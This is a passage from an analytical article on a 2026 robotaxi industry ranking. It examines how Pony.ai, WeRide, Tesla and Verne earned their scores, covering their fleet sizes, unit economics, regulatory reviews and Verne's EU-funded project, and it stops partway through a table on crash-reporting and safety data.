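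Pony.ai nevertheless reports that its fare revenue rose by nearly 400 percent in a year from the third quarter of 2025. Huxiu is more worried about product sales, mostly of robotaxis for partners' fleets, which rose from 39.3 to 46.6 percent of the company's total revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A partner whose cars get too few ride orders will not buy more, so this income could fall even while the existing fleet keeps running.

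### Which costs Pony.ai's break-even claim includes

Pony.ai says that its seventh-generation robotaxi covers its own costs in two cities. It announced this for Guangzhou in Pony.ai's *PONY AI Inc. Realized Gen-7 Robotaxi city-wide UE Breakeven* (2025) and for Shenzhen in Pony.ai's *PONY AI Inc. Achieved Gen-7 Robotaxi UE Breakeven in Shenzhen* (2026). "UE" stands for unit economics, the revenue and costs of a single car. In the Shenzhen announcement the company lists the main costs it counted:

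- depreciation of the vehicle and its self-driving equipment
- electricity and charging
- routine maintenance
- remote assistance
- insurance
- staff who look after the cars on the ground
- parking and network infrastructure

This is a fairly complete list of what it takes to keep a car on the road. Including remote assistance is especially important, because a company could make a car look profitable by leaving out the cost of the people who help it.

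Depreciation depends on what the car costs and how long it lasts. In *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026), the company expects the 2027 version of the car to cost less than 230,000 yuan (about $34,000) in China, including the self-driving equipment. The cars now on the road may have cost more. The company also says it has cut the cost of parts for the self-driving equipment by 70 percent.

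A car that costs 230,000 yuan and lasts five years depreciates by 126 yuan a day, or 37 percent of the 338 yuan a car earned daily in Shenzhen. This leaves 212 yuan for everything else on the list. If the car lasts eight years, depreciation falls to 79 yuan a day. Pony.ai does not say in the announcement which lifetime it assumed, and the difference of 47 yuan a day could easily turn a small loss into a small profit.

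The claims also cover short periods. The Guangzhou result is a two-week average from November 2025, just after the new car entered commercial service there, when curiosity may have brought in extra customers. The Shenzhen result covers one month that included the Chinese New Year, and Pony.ai says holiday travel increased demand. Cars averaged 23 orders a day in both cities. The company warns investors that the Shenzhen result applies only to that city, rests on assumptions and may not last.

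Huxiu points out that the calculation leaves out research at headquarters, launches in new cities and expansion abroad. These are by far the larger costs. In the third quarter, Pony.ai's gross profit from all its businesses was $7.9 million, while research, sales and administration cost $76.6 million. Cars that only break even contribute nothing to those expenses, however many the company has. If each car instead made 50 yuan a day after its own costs, Pony.ai would need more than 110,000 cars to cover overheads of this size. Caixin's *Pony AI Achieves Per-Vehicle Profit Milestone in Two Cities* (2026) reported the milestone together with the company's continuing losses.

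Better margins per car would help more than a larger fleet alone, and there is some independent evidence that margins are improving. When Pony.ai renewed its policies, insurers charged 19 percent less per seventh-generation car. The premium is now about 40 percent of that for a taxi with a driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025. Insurers lose money if they underestimate the damage a car will cause, so their prices are more persuasive than a company's own safety claims, although a large fleet can also negotiate a discount.

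Pony.ai has less to show abroad. Early in 2026 it began driverless trials in Dubai and planned to start charging passengers there later in the year, with a fleet of hundreds of cars, according to its *Pony.ai Advances Dual-engine Business Strategy with Dubai Driverless Robotaxi Deployment* (2026). The international section of its third-quarter results covers Zagreb (where Verne uses its software), London, Manchester and Kazakhstan, but not Dubai. Pony.ai and Uber also plan to put more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities, according to Huxiu. Pony.ai says its pipeline of more than 4,000 cars for foreign markets is still under negotiation.

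### WeRide: 56.9 points

WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports that robotaxis brought in more than 100 million yuan ($15 million) in the third quarter, three times as much as a year earlier, with over 90 percent of it coming from outside China.

Robotaxis still account for only about a third of WeRide's total revenue of 321.5 million yuan. The rest came from driver-assistance software for carmakers, driverless buses and street sweepers, and a subsidiary that sells training data for AI and robots. WeRide describes how fast some of these businesses grew but does not publish their revenue, according to ifeng Finance's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026).

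The same mixture affects fleet size. WeRide counted about 4,100 Level 4 vehicles at the end of October, but only a little over 2,300 were robotaxis. An index that used the larger number would place WeRide well ahead of Pony.ai, whose 2,768 vehicles are all robotaxis.

WeRide's foreign business is concentrated in Abu Dhabi and Dubai. It runs driverless commercial services in both cities, and by October these covered more than 70 percent of the central districts, according to Huxiu. WeRide wants to cover them completely by the end of 2026. Its Middle Eastern fleet grew from about 400 robotaxis at the end of July to about 600 at the end of October. Local partners pay for the cars and run the service, while WeRide provides the technology and remote support, so it can expand without buying every car itself. It credits its foreign business for much of the rise in its gross margin to 43 percent,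 compared with 17.8 percent at Pony.ai.

WeRide's foreign revenue seems too high to consist of fares alone. More than 90 million yuan in a quarter, spread over roughly 500 cars, is almost 2,000 yuan ($290) per car per day, nearly six times what Pony.ai's cars earned in Shenzhen. Fares in the Gulf are higher than in China, but WeRide has to share them with its partners. The total probably includes one-off payments for cars or equipment, which would shrink if the fleet stopped growing.

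WeRide earned less than 10 percent of its robotaxi revenue, or about 10 million yuan, in China, where it probably kept most of the roughly 1,400 robotaxis it had outside the Middle East in July. That is less than 80 yuan per car per day. Yet WeRide says that its domestic robotaxis averaged 21 orders a day, which would bring in about 310 yuan per car per day at Pony.ai's revenue per ride. Many of the cars may be idle or used for testing, and the average may cover only those in service. Partners could also own some of the cars and keep most of the fares. In either case, the size of WeRide's Chinese fleet is a poor measure of how much paid work it does.

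WeRide also claims positive unit economics in Guangzhou. The results don't give the profit or loss per car or list the costs included, so this claim is harder to assess than Pony.ai's. Huxiu's reporting on the Middle East is inconsistent, with WeRide's robotaxi business there described as making an operating profit in one passage and as close to breaking even in another.

### WeRide's partnership with Uber and its European projects

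Uber brings WeRide customers that WeRide would otherwise have to find itself. WeRide calls itself Uber's largest self-driving partner outside the United States, by number of driverless robotaxis on Uber's platform. That count excludes cars ordered through other apps, so WeRide's claim does not conflict with the claim that Apollo Go has the largest driverless fleet in Dubai.

In September 2026, WeRide, Uber and the fleet operator AVOMO received a national Level 4 licence in Spain. WeRide describes it as an operating licence for passenger cars, but for now it authorises testing, and the company has only begun to map the Madrid area. WeRide is further along in Switzerland, where it offers rides in the canton of Zurich, working with the Swiss national railway, and runs a bus without a safety operator at Zurich airport. It is also expanding a bus service in Belgium and has begun testing buses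 in Slovakia. Buses can help WeRide win the trust of European authorities, but they should not count as robotaxis.

WeRide's losses are growing along with its revenue. Its reported loss of 310 million yuan was almost the same as a year earlier, but only because WeRide reversed share-based pay it had booked for employees who then left. Excluding share-based pay and changes in the value of investments, the loss grew by 22.1 percent to 336.5 million yuan. WeRide spent 1.45 times its revenue on research.

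WeRide's chief financial officer says the company has enough cash for more than four years. ifeng Finance calculates that its cash and similar holdings fell by about 2.47 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, to 4.66 billion. At that pace, the rest would last about 17 months. The fall may include one-off spending, and the company does not disclose its operating cash flow in these results, but the cash will last four years only if WeRide uses much less of it from now on.

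It is not obvious why WeRide was 6.5 points behind Pony.ai in July. Their robotaxi fleets were similar in size. Pony.ai had 1,975 vehicles at the end of June, and WeRide had more than 1,800 a month later. WeRide was further ahead in foreign driverless service, while Pony.ai had the stronger business in large Chinese cities. OMEGA probably gave more credit for the Chinese business, or Pony.ai's more detailed revenue figures were easier to score.

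### Tesla: 42.7 points

Tesla's cars drive using cameras and a neural network trained on recordings of human driving, without the lidar that Waymo and Apollo Go use. Cameras are cheap, so Tesla can put the same hardware in every car it sells and collect data from all of them. But the software must estimate distances from images, while lidar measures them directly. If glare or fog affects the cameras, the car also has no second kind of sensor to check them against.

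Private owners use a version called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that needs an attentive driver. Customers have driven billions of miles with it. Active subscriptions reached 1.74 million in the third quarter of 2026, 67 percent more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (Su, 2026).

Tesla's driverless service is much smaller. By the end of September, its robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) with nobody supervising. Tesla's European customers alone had driven 50 times as far with the supervised version, and Waymo's cars in California drive more than 2 million miles in a week. Tesla's driverless total was eight times as high as in the previous quarter. If that compares running totals, Tesla had completed only about 250,000 driverless miles when the index ranked it fifth.

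Supervised miles are useful for training because they contain rare situations that a small fleet would take years to meet. They are much weaker evidence that a car can drive alone, because when the software makes a mistake and the owner brakes, the trip ends safely and its miles still count as a success. A company could show how good its software is by publishing how often owners prevent a crash, but nobody can work out that rate from the mileage alone.

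The driverless record is too short to show much about serious crashes. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence range for its fatal crash rate is about 3/*n*. For 2 million miles, this is one fatal crash every 670,000 miles. American traffic kills about one person every 80 million miles, so a car far more dangerous than a human driver could still cover 2 million miles without a fatal crash. The record can show more about minor crashes, which are much more common.

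Tesla was running driverless cars in Austin, Houston and Dallas by June 2026 and opened in Miami in July. Dallas is its second-busiest market. Tesla's first robotaxi safety report lists 608,130 miles there without a safety monitor between January 22 and October 18, according to IT Home's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). From November 11, its Model Y robotaxis in Dallas ran around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat.

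### Tesla on the Texas vehicle register

The Texas register shows that Tesla has expanded quickly. Most of the growth comes from the Cybercab, a two-seat car that Tesla built as a robotaxi.

| Date in 2026 | All Teslas on the register | Cybercabs |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 42 | 0 |
| Mid-June | 69 | 0 |
| September 1 | about 314 | 45 |
| October 8 | no figure | 319 |
| End of October | no figure | 573 |
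| November 17 | 1,507 | 773 |
| November 26 | no figure | 1,107 |

The September count comes from Chequan Neican's *特斯拉将Cybercab纳入Robotaxi运营体系，登记45辆* (2026), and the latest count comes from IT Home's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026). Tesla registered 285 Cybercabs on Thanksgiving Day. It first passed Waymo in Texas on November 10, fell behind for a few days, and then led 1,507 to 1,321 after it registered 201 cars on November 17.

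A car on the register may not carry passengers yet. Tesla began using Cybercabs for rides in Austin on September 3, and in October it announced that more than 300 were in service there, according to EcoPortal's *Tesla supera los 300 Cybercabs en Austin* (2026). The register had reached 319 only days earlier, and Tesla had added 150 of them on October 8. Either the new cars began carrying passengers almost immediately, or Tesla's "in service" count included cars that weren't carrying passengers yet.

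The gap had widened by November, when riders had recorded 518 of the 1,107 registered Cybercabs (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026). Riders will have missed some cars, so more than 518 may have been working. But the count includes every car ever recorded, so fewer could have been on the road on any given day. Many of the unrecorded cars were probably waiting for Tesla to launch in the next city. Tesla opened Cybercab rides in Dallas around November 20, according to JRJ's *特斯拉得州Cybercab注册量达1107辆，感恩节单日注册285辆* (2026), an AI-written report on a Chinese financial site. Shortly before, a video had shown more than 50 of the cars in a parking lot there.

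### The federal review of the Cybercab

The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and American safety standards were written for cars with a driver. A manufacturer does not need government approval before it sells a new model. The manufacturer itself certifies that the car meets the standards, and the road-safety regulator NHTSA can check afterwards.

In September 2026, just after the first public rides, NHTSA began examining how Tesla had reached that conclusion for about 1,000 Cybercabs, Huxiu reports. The agency is reviewing the certification, not investigating a crash or a known defect, and the review does not mean that the car is unsafe or breaks the rules. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information. When Tesla asked for more time, the agency allowed only 30 extra days, until October 30, according to Su.

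Tesla has certified that the Cybercab complies. Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks a steering wheel, applied for a federal exemption instead. Tesla's approach is faster, but the risk grows with the fleet. If NHTSA rejects the certification, Tesla may have to change or withdraw every Cybercab at once, and only its Model Y robotaxis could continue as before. Tesla registered almost 800 more Cybercabs in Texas between October 8 and November 26, so the review has not slowed it down yet.

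### Second in 2025, fifth in 2026

Tesla fell from second place on the July 2025 leaderboard to fifth in the index, but this does not mean that its business got worse. In July 2025 its robotaxis still had safety monitors on board, and The Road to Autonomy gave it credit partly for its plans. The second place covered only Tesla's robotaxis, because the leaderboard had a separate category for privately owned autonomous vehicles, which Tesla led.

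The 2026 index instead rewards current driverless business, and Tesla still had little of it in early June. If OMEGA gave Tesla an average of 60 on partnerships, manufacturing and safety, worth 18 points, its average on the other three factors would be only about 35. Tesla could also hardly have stayed second once Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide joined the comparison.

This arguably undervalues Tesla. Most robotaxi companies need years and a carmaker's help to build a large fleet. Tesla's factory in Texas can already build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, according to Su. At full capacity, it could build as many cars in about a week as WeRide has in its entire robotaxi fleet. Tesla also had more than $45 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It plans to invest €3 billion in its site near Berlin, where a new plant could build up to a million Cybercabs a year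 from 2029. If the software is ready, Tesla could overtake most of its competitors within months, and an investor who waited for the index to reflect this would be late.

The register supports part of this argument. Tesla went from 69 vehicles in Texas to more than 1,500 in just over five months. A reader who took Tesla's July score of 42.7 points as a forecast would have badly underestimated the company.

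But Tesla was not short of cars. It had about 1,000 Cybercabs when NHTSA began its review in September, yet only 45 were on the Texas register at the start of that month. In Miami, most of the Teslas that The Road to Autonomy's staff found in July were parked. Tesla has to show in each city that its software can drive without help, and it needs staff, charging points and permission from regulators. Building more cars does not meet these needs, and a company that could add 100,000 cars gains little from them if it can safely supervise only a few hundred.

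The index also counts Tesla's factories, since manufacturing is one of its six factors. If manufacturing has a weight of 10 percent, a perfect score adds 10 points. Giving it much more weight would repeat the weakness of the 2025 leaderboard, which put Tesla second a year before it had more than a few dozen robotaxis in Texas. Because the index measures present business, a successful expansion raises a company's score late, but companies get no points for expansions that never happen.

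Tesla can also earn the missing points by running the service. To reach WeRide's July score, it would need about 20 more points each for operations, scale and revenue. The cars it has put on the road since September should already have brought it closer, though WeRide has also been growing.

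## Verne: what 14th place rests on

In early July 2026, Verne had about ten robotaxis, all in Zagreb, Croatia. A Chinese carmaker had built them, Pony.ai supplied the software, and every car had a safety operator on board. Most of Verne's 17.8 points probably came from its partnerships, manufacturing plans and safety score, and only a few from the service.

### A two-seat car without a steering wheel

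Verne belongs to the Rimac Group, the electric sports car business of the Croatian entrepreneur Mate Rimac. It began as Project 3 Mobility, according to Balkan Green Energy News. Rimac presented its robotaxi in June 2024 and named it after Jules Verne.

The car has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Fortune (2025) called Verne one of Europe's most ambitious robotaxi projects because it was designing a vehicle from scratch instead of converting an existing one. Domus' *Rimac to launch the Verne self-driving robotaxi in Europe in 2026* (2024) described the car's 43-inch screen and 17 loudspeakers and reported Rimac's promise that the service would be "affordable for all". Verne said it had agreements with 11 cities in Europe and the Middle East and was negotiating with more than 30 others.

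Verne originally planned to use Mobileye's self-driving system, according to OECD's *Rimac to launch Verne autonomous robo-taxi in Europe by 2026* (2024). It opened its service with Pony.ai's system, in a car Pony.ai had already equipped. Verne has not given up the two-seater. Rimac said the company had built more than sixty prototypes for crash and wind-tunnel tests and other purposes, according to Total Croatia News' *Robotaxis to Drive on Zagreb’s Roads Next Year?*. Construction of a factory in Lučko, on the edge of Zagreb, began in early 2025 with what The Recursive describes as private capital.

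### €1.99 a ride in Zagreb

Verne opened its service to the public on April 8, 2026 with nine cars, as Juurikas reported in *Verne robotaxi service launches for PUBLIC in Zagreb with 9 robotaxis* (2026). The cars are electric Arcfox Alpha T5s, made by the Chinese carmaker BAIC. People had to join a waiting list before they could use the app. Rides cost a promotional €1.99 and ran from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m., with at most two passengers and no pets.

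Verne released a 20-minute video of its chief executive, Marko Pejković, taking the first paid ride on March 30. At one point the car slowed to 40 kilometres an hour where it should have slowed only to 70, and the safety operator reported the fault. Passengers could not yet open the left rear door. Pony.ai's software needed changes for Europe, where cars may not turn right on a red light, unlike in China. Pejković said remote staff would be able to give a car without an operator permission to proceed, but would not be able to drive it.

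By May the fleet had grown to about ten cars, and Verne said around 90 percent of passengers had rated it four or five stars (Simmonds, 2026, *Zagreb Passengers Shower Praise on Verne Robotaxi Service*). These passengers had signed up for a waiting list and paid very little, so the figure shows that early users enjoyed the rides but not how many people would pay a normal fare.

The fare does not cover the wages of the operators in the driver's seat, let alone the cars, electricity or software. If each of ten cars provided 20 rides a day, the peak reported for Apollo Go in Wuhan, Verne would take in €398 a day. Ten cars working 14 hours a day need 140 hours of operators' time, so fares would bring in about €2.80 for each hour an operator works. Over a quarter, that would be about €36,000, compared with Pony.ai's $12.1 million.

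### Where the 17.8 points come from

Malus reported in July that Verne scored 48 for commercialisation, 35 for manufacturing and 45 for safety. The press coverage omits its factor scores for operations, scale and revenue, but Verne's total score limits what they can be.

Operations, scale and revenue make up 70 percent of the composite, as Axios reported. If the index is a weighted sum and the other three factors count for 10 percent each, Verne's known scores contribute

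0.10 × 48 + 0.10 × 35 + 0.10 × 45 = 12.8 points.

That leaves 5.0 points for operations, scale and revenue together, an average of 5.0 / 0.70, or about 7 out of 100. The true weights may differ, but even if one factor accounted for the whole 30 percent, the average would stay between about 5 and 10.

| How the 30% is divided | Points from the known scores | Points left | Average for operations, scale and revenue |
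|---|---|---|---|
| All on commercialisation | 14.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 10% each | 12.8 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| All on manufacturing | 10.5 | 7.3 | 10.4 |

With equal weights, Verne got 72 percent of its points from factors that make up 30 percent of the index. Apollo Go got at most 37 percent of its points from those factors.

Brulte explained the ranking to the Croatian technology site Netokracija. He said that by starting a commercial service in Zagreb, even with safety operators, Verne had taken a concrete step that many competitors had not, according to the summary in Monitor.hr's *Hrvatski robotaksi među svjetskom elitom*. He also named its partnerships as an important advantage.

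This seems to clash with the breakdown, in which the service received very few points. One possible explanation is that the launch also earns points under OMEGA's commercial factor, which Malus calls "commercialisation", a term broad enough to include opening a service to paying customers. The launch may also have put Verne ahead of the companies just below it, since a few points can greatly affect a company's rank near the bottom of the list.

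Verne's manufacturing score of 35 is harder to explain, because none of the cars carrying passengers in Zagreb came from its factory. In June, OMEGA gave Mobileye no credit for a robotaxi service that the company had only announced. Verne has gone further by building prototypes and starting a factory, but it has not put its own car into service, so its score suggests that OMEGA gives some credit for preparation. At a weight of 10 percent, the manufacturing score added 3.5 points, a fifth of Verne's total.

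Verne's safety score of 45 can't be based on much driving either. About ten cars had carried the public for three months, with people on board to correct mistakes. The score makes more sense if the safety factor measures transparency, because Verne had published a video of its car making an error.

Given Verne's low total, OMEGA probably scores fleet size roughly in proportion to the number of cars, gives it less than a third of the 70 percent, or discounts cars with safety operators. If Waymo's June fleet scores 100, ten cars would score 0.3 on a proportional scale and 28 on a logarithmic one that starts at one car. At a third of the 70 percent, a score of 28 would add 6.5 points to the composite, more than the 5.0 that Verne has left.

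Partnerships and plans can lift a small company above one with a better service. A company that averaged 25 on operations, scale and revenue but scored zero on everything else would have 17.5 points and rank below Verne, even though its average on those three factors would be more than three times Verne's. Nobody has reported the factor scores of the companies ranked near Verne, including Tensor Auto and HUMAIN, so it is unknown whether this happened to a real company.

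### "Great recognition"

The headline of Malus' article called the ranking "great recognition" for Verne and placed it among the world's 15 best robotaxis. The daily Večernji list ran the article under the same headline. But the index had only 16 companies, so every company except the last was in the top 15. Verne's score was less than a quarter of Waymo's.

Monitor.hr's headline also placed Verne among the world's elite, but added that it had ranked 14th "despite weak operating numbers", which is closer to what the scores show. Verne does have something to be proud of, since it had paying customers in a European city while much larger companies were still testing on the continent. But the index measures commercial strength, and Verne was close to the bottom of the list on that measure.

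### Ten cars and two companies

Verne owns the Zagreb fleet and Pony.ai supplies the driving system, under a partnership that also includes Uber. Customers can order the cars through Verne's app or Uber's, and Uber intends to invest in Verne, according to EVwire. Pony.ai lists Zagreb among its foreign markets in its quarterly results. The same ten cars could therefore count towards the scale and operations scores of both companies, and their agreement could raise both partnership scores.

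Axios and TechCrunch mention no rule for shared cars in their descriptions of the index. Counting these cars twice is defensible when judging each company separately, because Verne runs the fleet and Pony.ai drives it. It is misleading when companies are added together, for example to compare Europe with China, because one car in Zagreb would count for both.

For now the effect on Pony.ai is negligible, because the ten cars that made up Verne's whole fleet were only about 0.5 percent of Pony.ai's at the end of June. This could change if the partners' plans succeed. According to *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* (Popa, 2026), Pony.ai and Verne want more than 2,000 robotaxis on European roads. Pony.ai and Uber have announced a target of the same size for five European cities, and these may well be mostly the same cars. If an index credited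 2,000 cars to both Verne and Pony.ai, it would count them as 4,000.

European rules make it difficult to build such a fleet quickly. Popa writes that the only EU-wide approval for fully automated cars covers at most 1,500 a year. Otherwise a company needs permission from each country, as Verne and Pony.ai obtained in Croatia.

### Driverless rides since September

On September 10, 2026, Verne and Pony.ai began carrying passengers in Zagreb with no safety operator in the car. San Vicente (2026), in *À Zagreb, des robotaxis roulent sans personne à bord*, called this a European first but noted that only a few invited passengers could take part. Popa reported that passengers book these rides through Uber, but Index.hr's *Pogledajte kako Rimčev robotaksi sam vozi od Buzina do Tuđmana* describes them as test rides for invited passengers that the public cannot order through either app. Both accounts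 can be right if the invited passengers use Uber to book.

The 22-kilometre driverless route connects Verne's headquarters in the district of Buzin with a business district and the airport. The cars drive no faster than 80 kilometres an hour during the tests, so they take an ordinary road to the airport instead of the city's bypass. Verne says remote staff watch the rides but do not steer. Index.hr's *Robotaksiji bez vozača već se testiraju u Zagrebu. Verne sada zapošljava operatere* reported that, a week after the tests began, the company was looking for more people to do this work from a control centre.

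Journalists who took the trip in October were impressed. A reporter from Večernji list rode in the rain and noticed no sudden braking or lane changes, according to Index.hr. Novi list's *Vozili smo se zagrebačkim robotaksijem* (2026) describes a 17-minute ride to the airport on which some drivers honked because the car kept strictly to the traffic rules. Covering all 22 kilometres in that time would require an average speed of almost 78 kilometres an hour, so either the reporter travelled only part of the route or the 22 kilometres include the way back. These smooth trips, like Smith's rides in Wuhan, are too few to show that the system is safe.

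Verne plans to extend its driverless routes to more than 100 kilometres across Zagreb and expand its fleet to 30 cars, according to Oslobođenje's *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje, bez vozača u vozilu* (2026). Verne's employees will use the service first, and the public should be able to order driverless rides in 2027. The expansion would triple the fleet, but Pony.ai added about 30 cars every three and a half days in the third quarter.

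The index rewards driverless services that earn revenue, so free or invitation-only tests should help Verne's score less than the public opening. If the opening raised Verne's average on operations, scale and revenue from 7 to 20 and nothing else changed, its total would rise by 9 points to about 27, still 16 points below Tesla's July score.

### The €89.7 million advance

In June 2023 the European Commission approved €179.5 million of Croatian state aid for the robotaxi project, according to the EU Urban Mobility Observatory (2023). The money came from Croatia's share of the EU's recovery fund. Verne received half of the aid, €89.7 million, as an advance.

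According to Total Croatia News, the contract required 50 to 100 vehicles in Zagreb with Level 5 autonomy, meaning they could drive anywhere. Verne had promised what even the leaders of the index do not offer. The Recursive writes that the goal was "quietly downgraded" to Level 4. The first deadline, in early 2024, moved several times, and the project period ended on August 30, 2026. The first driverless rides came 11 days later, in an Arcfox. Index.hr points out that the Arcfox is not the robotaxi for which Verne received European money.

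Verne set out its position on September 1, in a statement reported in Glas Slavonije's *Verne* (2026). It said it would return the advance if the final evaluation found that it had not fully met its obligations. It also said that the authorities had already confirmed several results, including the prototypes, the tests and Croatia's new rules on autonomous driving, and that private investors had put in more than €140 million. Three goals were still under evaluation:

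- 50,000 free vouchers for people with disabilities to ride in fully autonomous vehicles
- production of autonomous electric vehicles adapted to their needs
- specialised infrastructure in working order

Croatia's finance minister said the government would examine whether it could recover the money or use it for something else, according to IntelliNews' *Croatia's robotaxi project faces scrutiny over €89.7mn EU funding* (2026).

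On September 29, the deadline, Verne filed its final claim with SAFU, the Croatian agency that manages EU funds, and asked for no more money. HRT's *Tvrtka Vern Mate Rimca vraća sav dodijeljeni novac* (2026) reported that SAFU interprets this to mean Verne will return the whole advance. 24sata's *Rimac će morati vratiti 90 milijuna eura* said more bluntly that by claiming €0, the company had not even tried to justify its spending. The claim also makes the public less likely to learn how much of the project the authorities would have accepted.

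Two weeks later Verne still described repayment as conditional, saying it was "ready to return" the €89.7 million if necessary, according to tportal's *Verne u Zagreb uvodi poptuno autonomnu vožnju* (2026). That is nearly two-thirds of the €140 million Verne says it has raised privately, so repaying it could slow work on the two-seater and the factory. The two-seater and the factory are probably the main reasons for Verne's manufacturing score of 35.

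## How the order changes with the measure chosen

Apollo Go provided about 1 million driverless rides in the second quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu, down from 3.2 million in the first. Baidu attributed the drop partly to changes it had made in some Chinese cities for regulatory reasons. That is roughly 77,000 rides a week, while Waymo was selling more than 500,000. Four days after the quarter ended, Apollo Go ranked first in the index. Waymo would have ranked far ahead on rides alone, but Apollo Go leads on other measures.

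The table gives a recent figure for each company, with a dash where it has published none.

| Measure | Apollo Go | Waymo | Pony.ai | WeRide | Tesla | Verne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly rides | about 77,000 (Q2 2026) | over 500,000, all paid (June 2026) | – | – | – | – |
| Robotaxi fleet | – | 4,488 (Nov 2026) | 2,768 (Sept 2026) | over 2,300 (Oct 2026) | 1,507 in Texas (Nov 2026) | about 10 (July 2026) |
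| Rides per vehicle per day | up to 24 (Q2 2025) | about 20 (June 2026) | 23 in Shenzhen (early 2026) | over 21 in China (Q2 2026) | – | – |
| Cities | 30, including tests (Oct 2026) | 15 (Nov 2026) | 4 driverless in China (Q3 2026) | – | at least 4 (July 2026) | 1 (Nov 2026) |
| Countries with paid rides (late 2026) | 2 | 1 | 2, including Verne's cars | at least 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Quarterly robotaxi revenue | – | – | $17.8 million (Q3 2026) | about $15 million (Q3 2026) | – | – |
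| Cost per vehicle | just under $30,000 (2024) | about $150,000 for a Jaguar (2026 estimate) | under $34,000 (forecast for 2027) | – | – | – |

Waymo leads on rides and fleet size. The fleet row overstates how far along Tesla and Verne are, because many of the registered Teslas were not yet carrying passengers and Verne's cars still had safety operators for public rides. Apollo Go leads on number of cities, although its count includes cities where it only tests. Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide all have paying passengers in at least two countries.

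Pony.ai has the highest published robotaxi revenue, but Waymo almost certainly earns more. Sacra's estimate of Waymo's revenue for February comes to about $89 million a quarter, five times Pony.ai's figure. Apollo Go has the cheapest car, if Baidu's price from 2024 still holds. Tesla doesn't lead on any of these measures, but it would probably rank first by the number of robotaxis each company can build in a year.

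### Rides per vehicle

A large fleet is worth little if the cars stand idle, so it helps to divide rides by vehicles. For Waymo in June 2026, the figures from Axios give

500,000 rides ÷ 7 days ÷ 3,500 vehicles ≈ 20 rides per vehicle per day.

With the 3,871 vehicles in that month's recall filing, the result is about 18. Both figures are averages over the whole fleet, so cars that were charging, testing or under repair lower them.

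The average also hides differences between cities and seasons. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet in each area: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and dozens in Denver and San Antonio. In September Waymo provided about 51,000 rides a day in California, so each car there averaged at most about 24 rides a day. With the same number of cars, the average for July and August would have been about 20.

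For Apollo Go, the best pair of figures from one period is more than a year old. InsideEVs put its fleet at over 1,000 vehicles and reported the 2.2 million driverless rides that the company announced in August 2025 for the second quarter of that year:

2,200,000 rides ÷ 91 days ÷ 1,000 vehicles ≈ 24 rides per vehicle per day.

The true figure was probably lower, because the fleet was larger than 1,000. Baidu has published no fleet size for June 2026, the month of Waymo's figure, so the same calculation isn't possible for that month. If Apollo Go still had only 1,000 cars, its rides in the second quarter of 2026 would come to 11 per car per day, and a larger fleet would lower that number.

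The other two Chinese companies have similar numbers. Pony.ai reports 23 for Shenzhen, and Counterpoint Research's *Robotaxis have proved they can drive* (2026) puts WeRide at more than 21 in China in the second quarter. Huxiu gives WeRide a six-month average of 15, with a peak of 26, so the numbers depend more on the period chosen than on the company, and no company clearly leads on this measure.

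Waymo's recall filings show that its fleet roughly tripled between November 2024 and June 2026, so much of its growth in weekly rides came from more cars. Huxiu nevertheless presents Waymo as a model of how to raise weekly rides tenfold without adding cars, and describes Chinese fleets as less busy.

Rides per vehicle also leave out how far the cars drive for each ride. Waymo's cars in California drove 8.2 miles per ride in the third quarter, but passengers were on board for only 4.25 of those miles, according to Hubbard.

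### What companies must report about crashes

Safety is harder to compare than the number of rides, because a crash rate requires a count of crashes, the distance driven and an agreed definition of a crash. US reporting rules cover crashes much better than distance driven.

Since 2021, an order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of vehicles with automation above Level 1 if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explain that companies at first had to report any physical contact. One report described a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold closer to the one for human drivers, who typically must report a crash to the police if it causes an injury or $1,000 in damage.

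The federal order does not require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. Because other companies don't, nobody can know how often their cars crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

California goes further. Since 2014 it has required companies testing on its roads to report crashes that cause any amount of damage, and its Public Utilities Commission publishes mileage and collisions for passenger services. Waymo reported 201 collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact. That was down from 291 in the second quarter, even though it drove 18 percent more miles. Hubbard calculates a rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles, the lowest of the seven quarters available.

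China's 2021 national rules for road tests require a company to tell local authorities within 24 hours about a crash that kills or seriously injures someone. They do not require the company or the authorities to publish the report, and China has no national public database like NHTSA's. Outsiders learn about incidents mainly from the police, the press and passengers, as they did after the stoppage in Wuhan.

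### The insurance institute's study of Waymo

Huxiu cites a study by Teoh and colleagues that found Waymo had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. The study used crashes from July 2021 to December 2024.

The study began with 1,692 reports to NHTSA. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash left 736. Three researchers then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They settled disagreements by discussion and kept the doubtful cases. This left 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no driver.

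Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with everyone who drove in the same four urban areas. They took police-reported crashes from state databases and mileage from federal statistics, and excluded freeways because the driverless cars did not yet use them. Human drivers had about 900,000 crash involvements over 222 billion miles.

| Area | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
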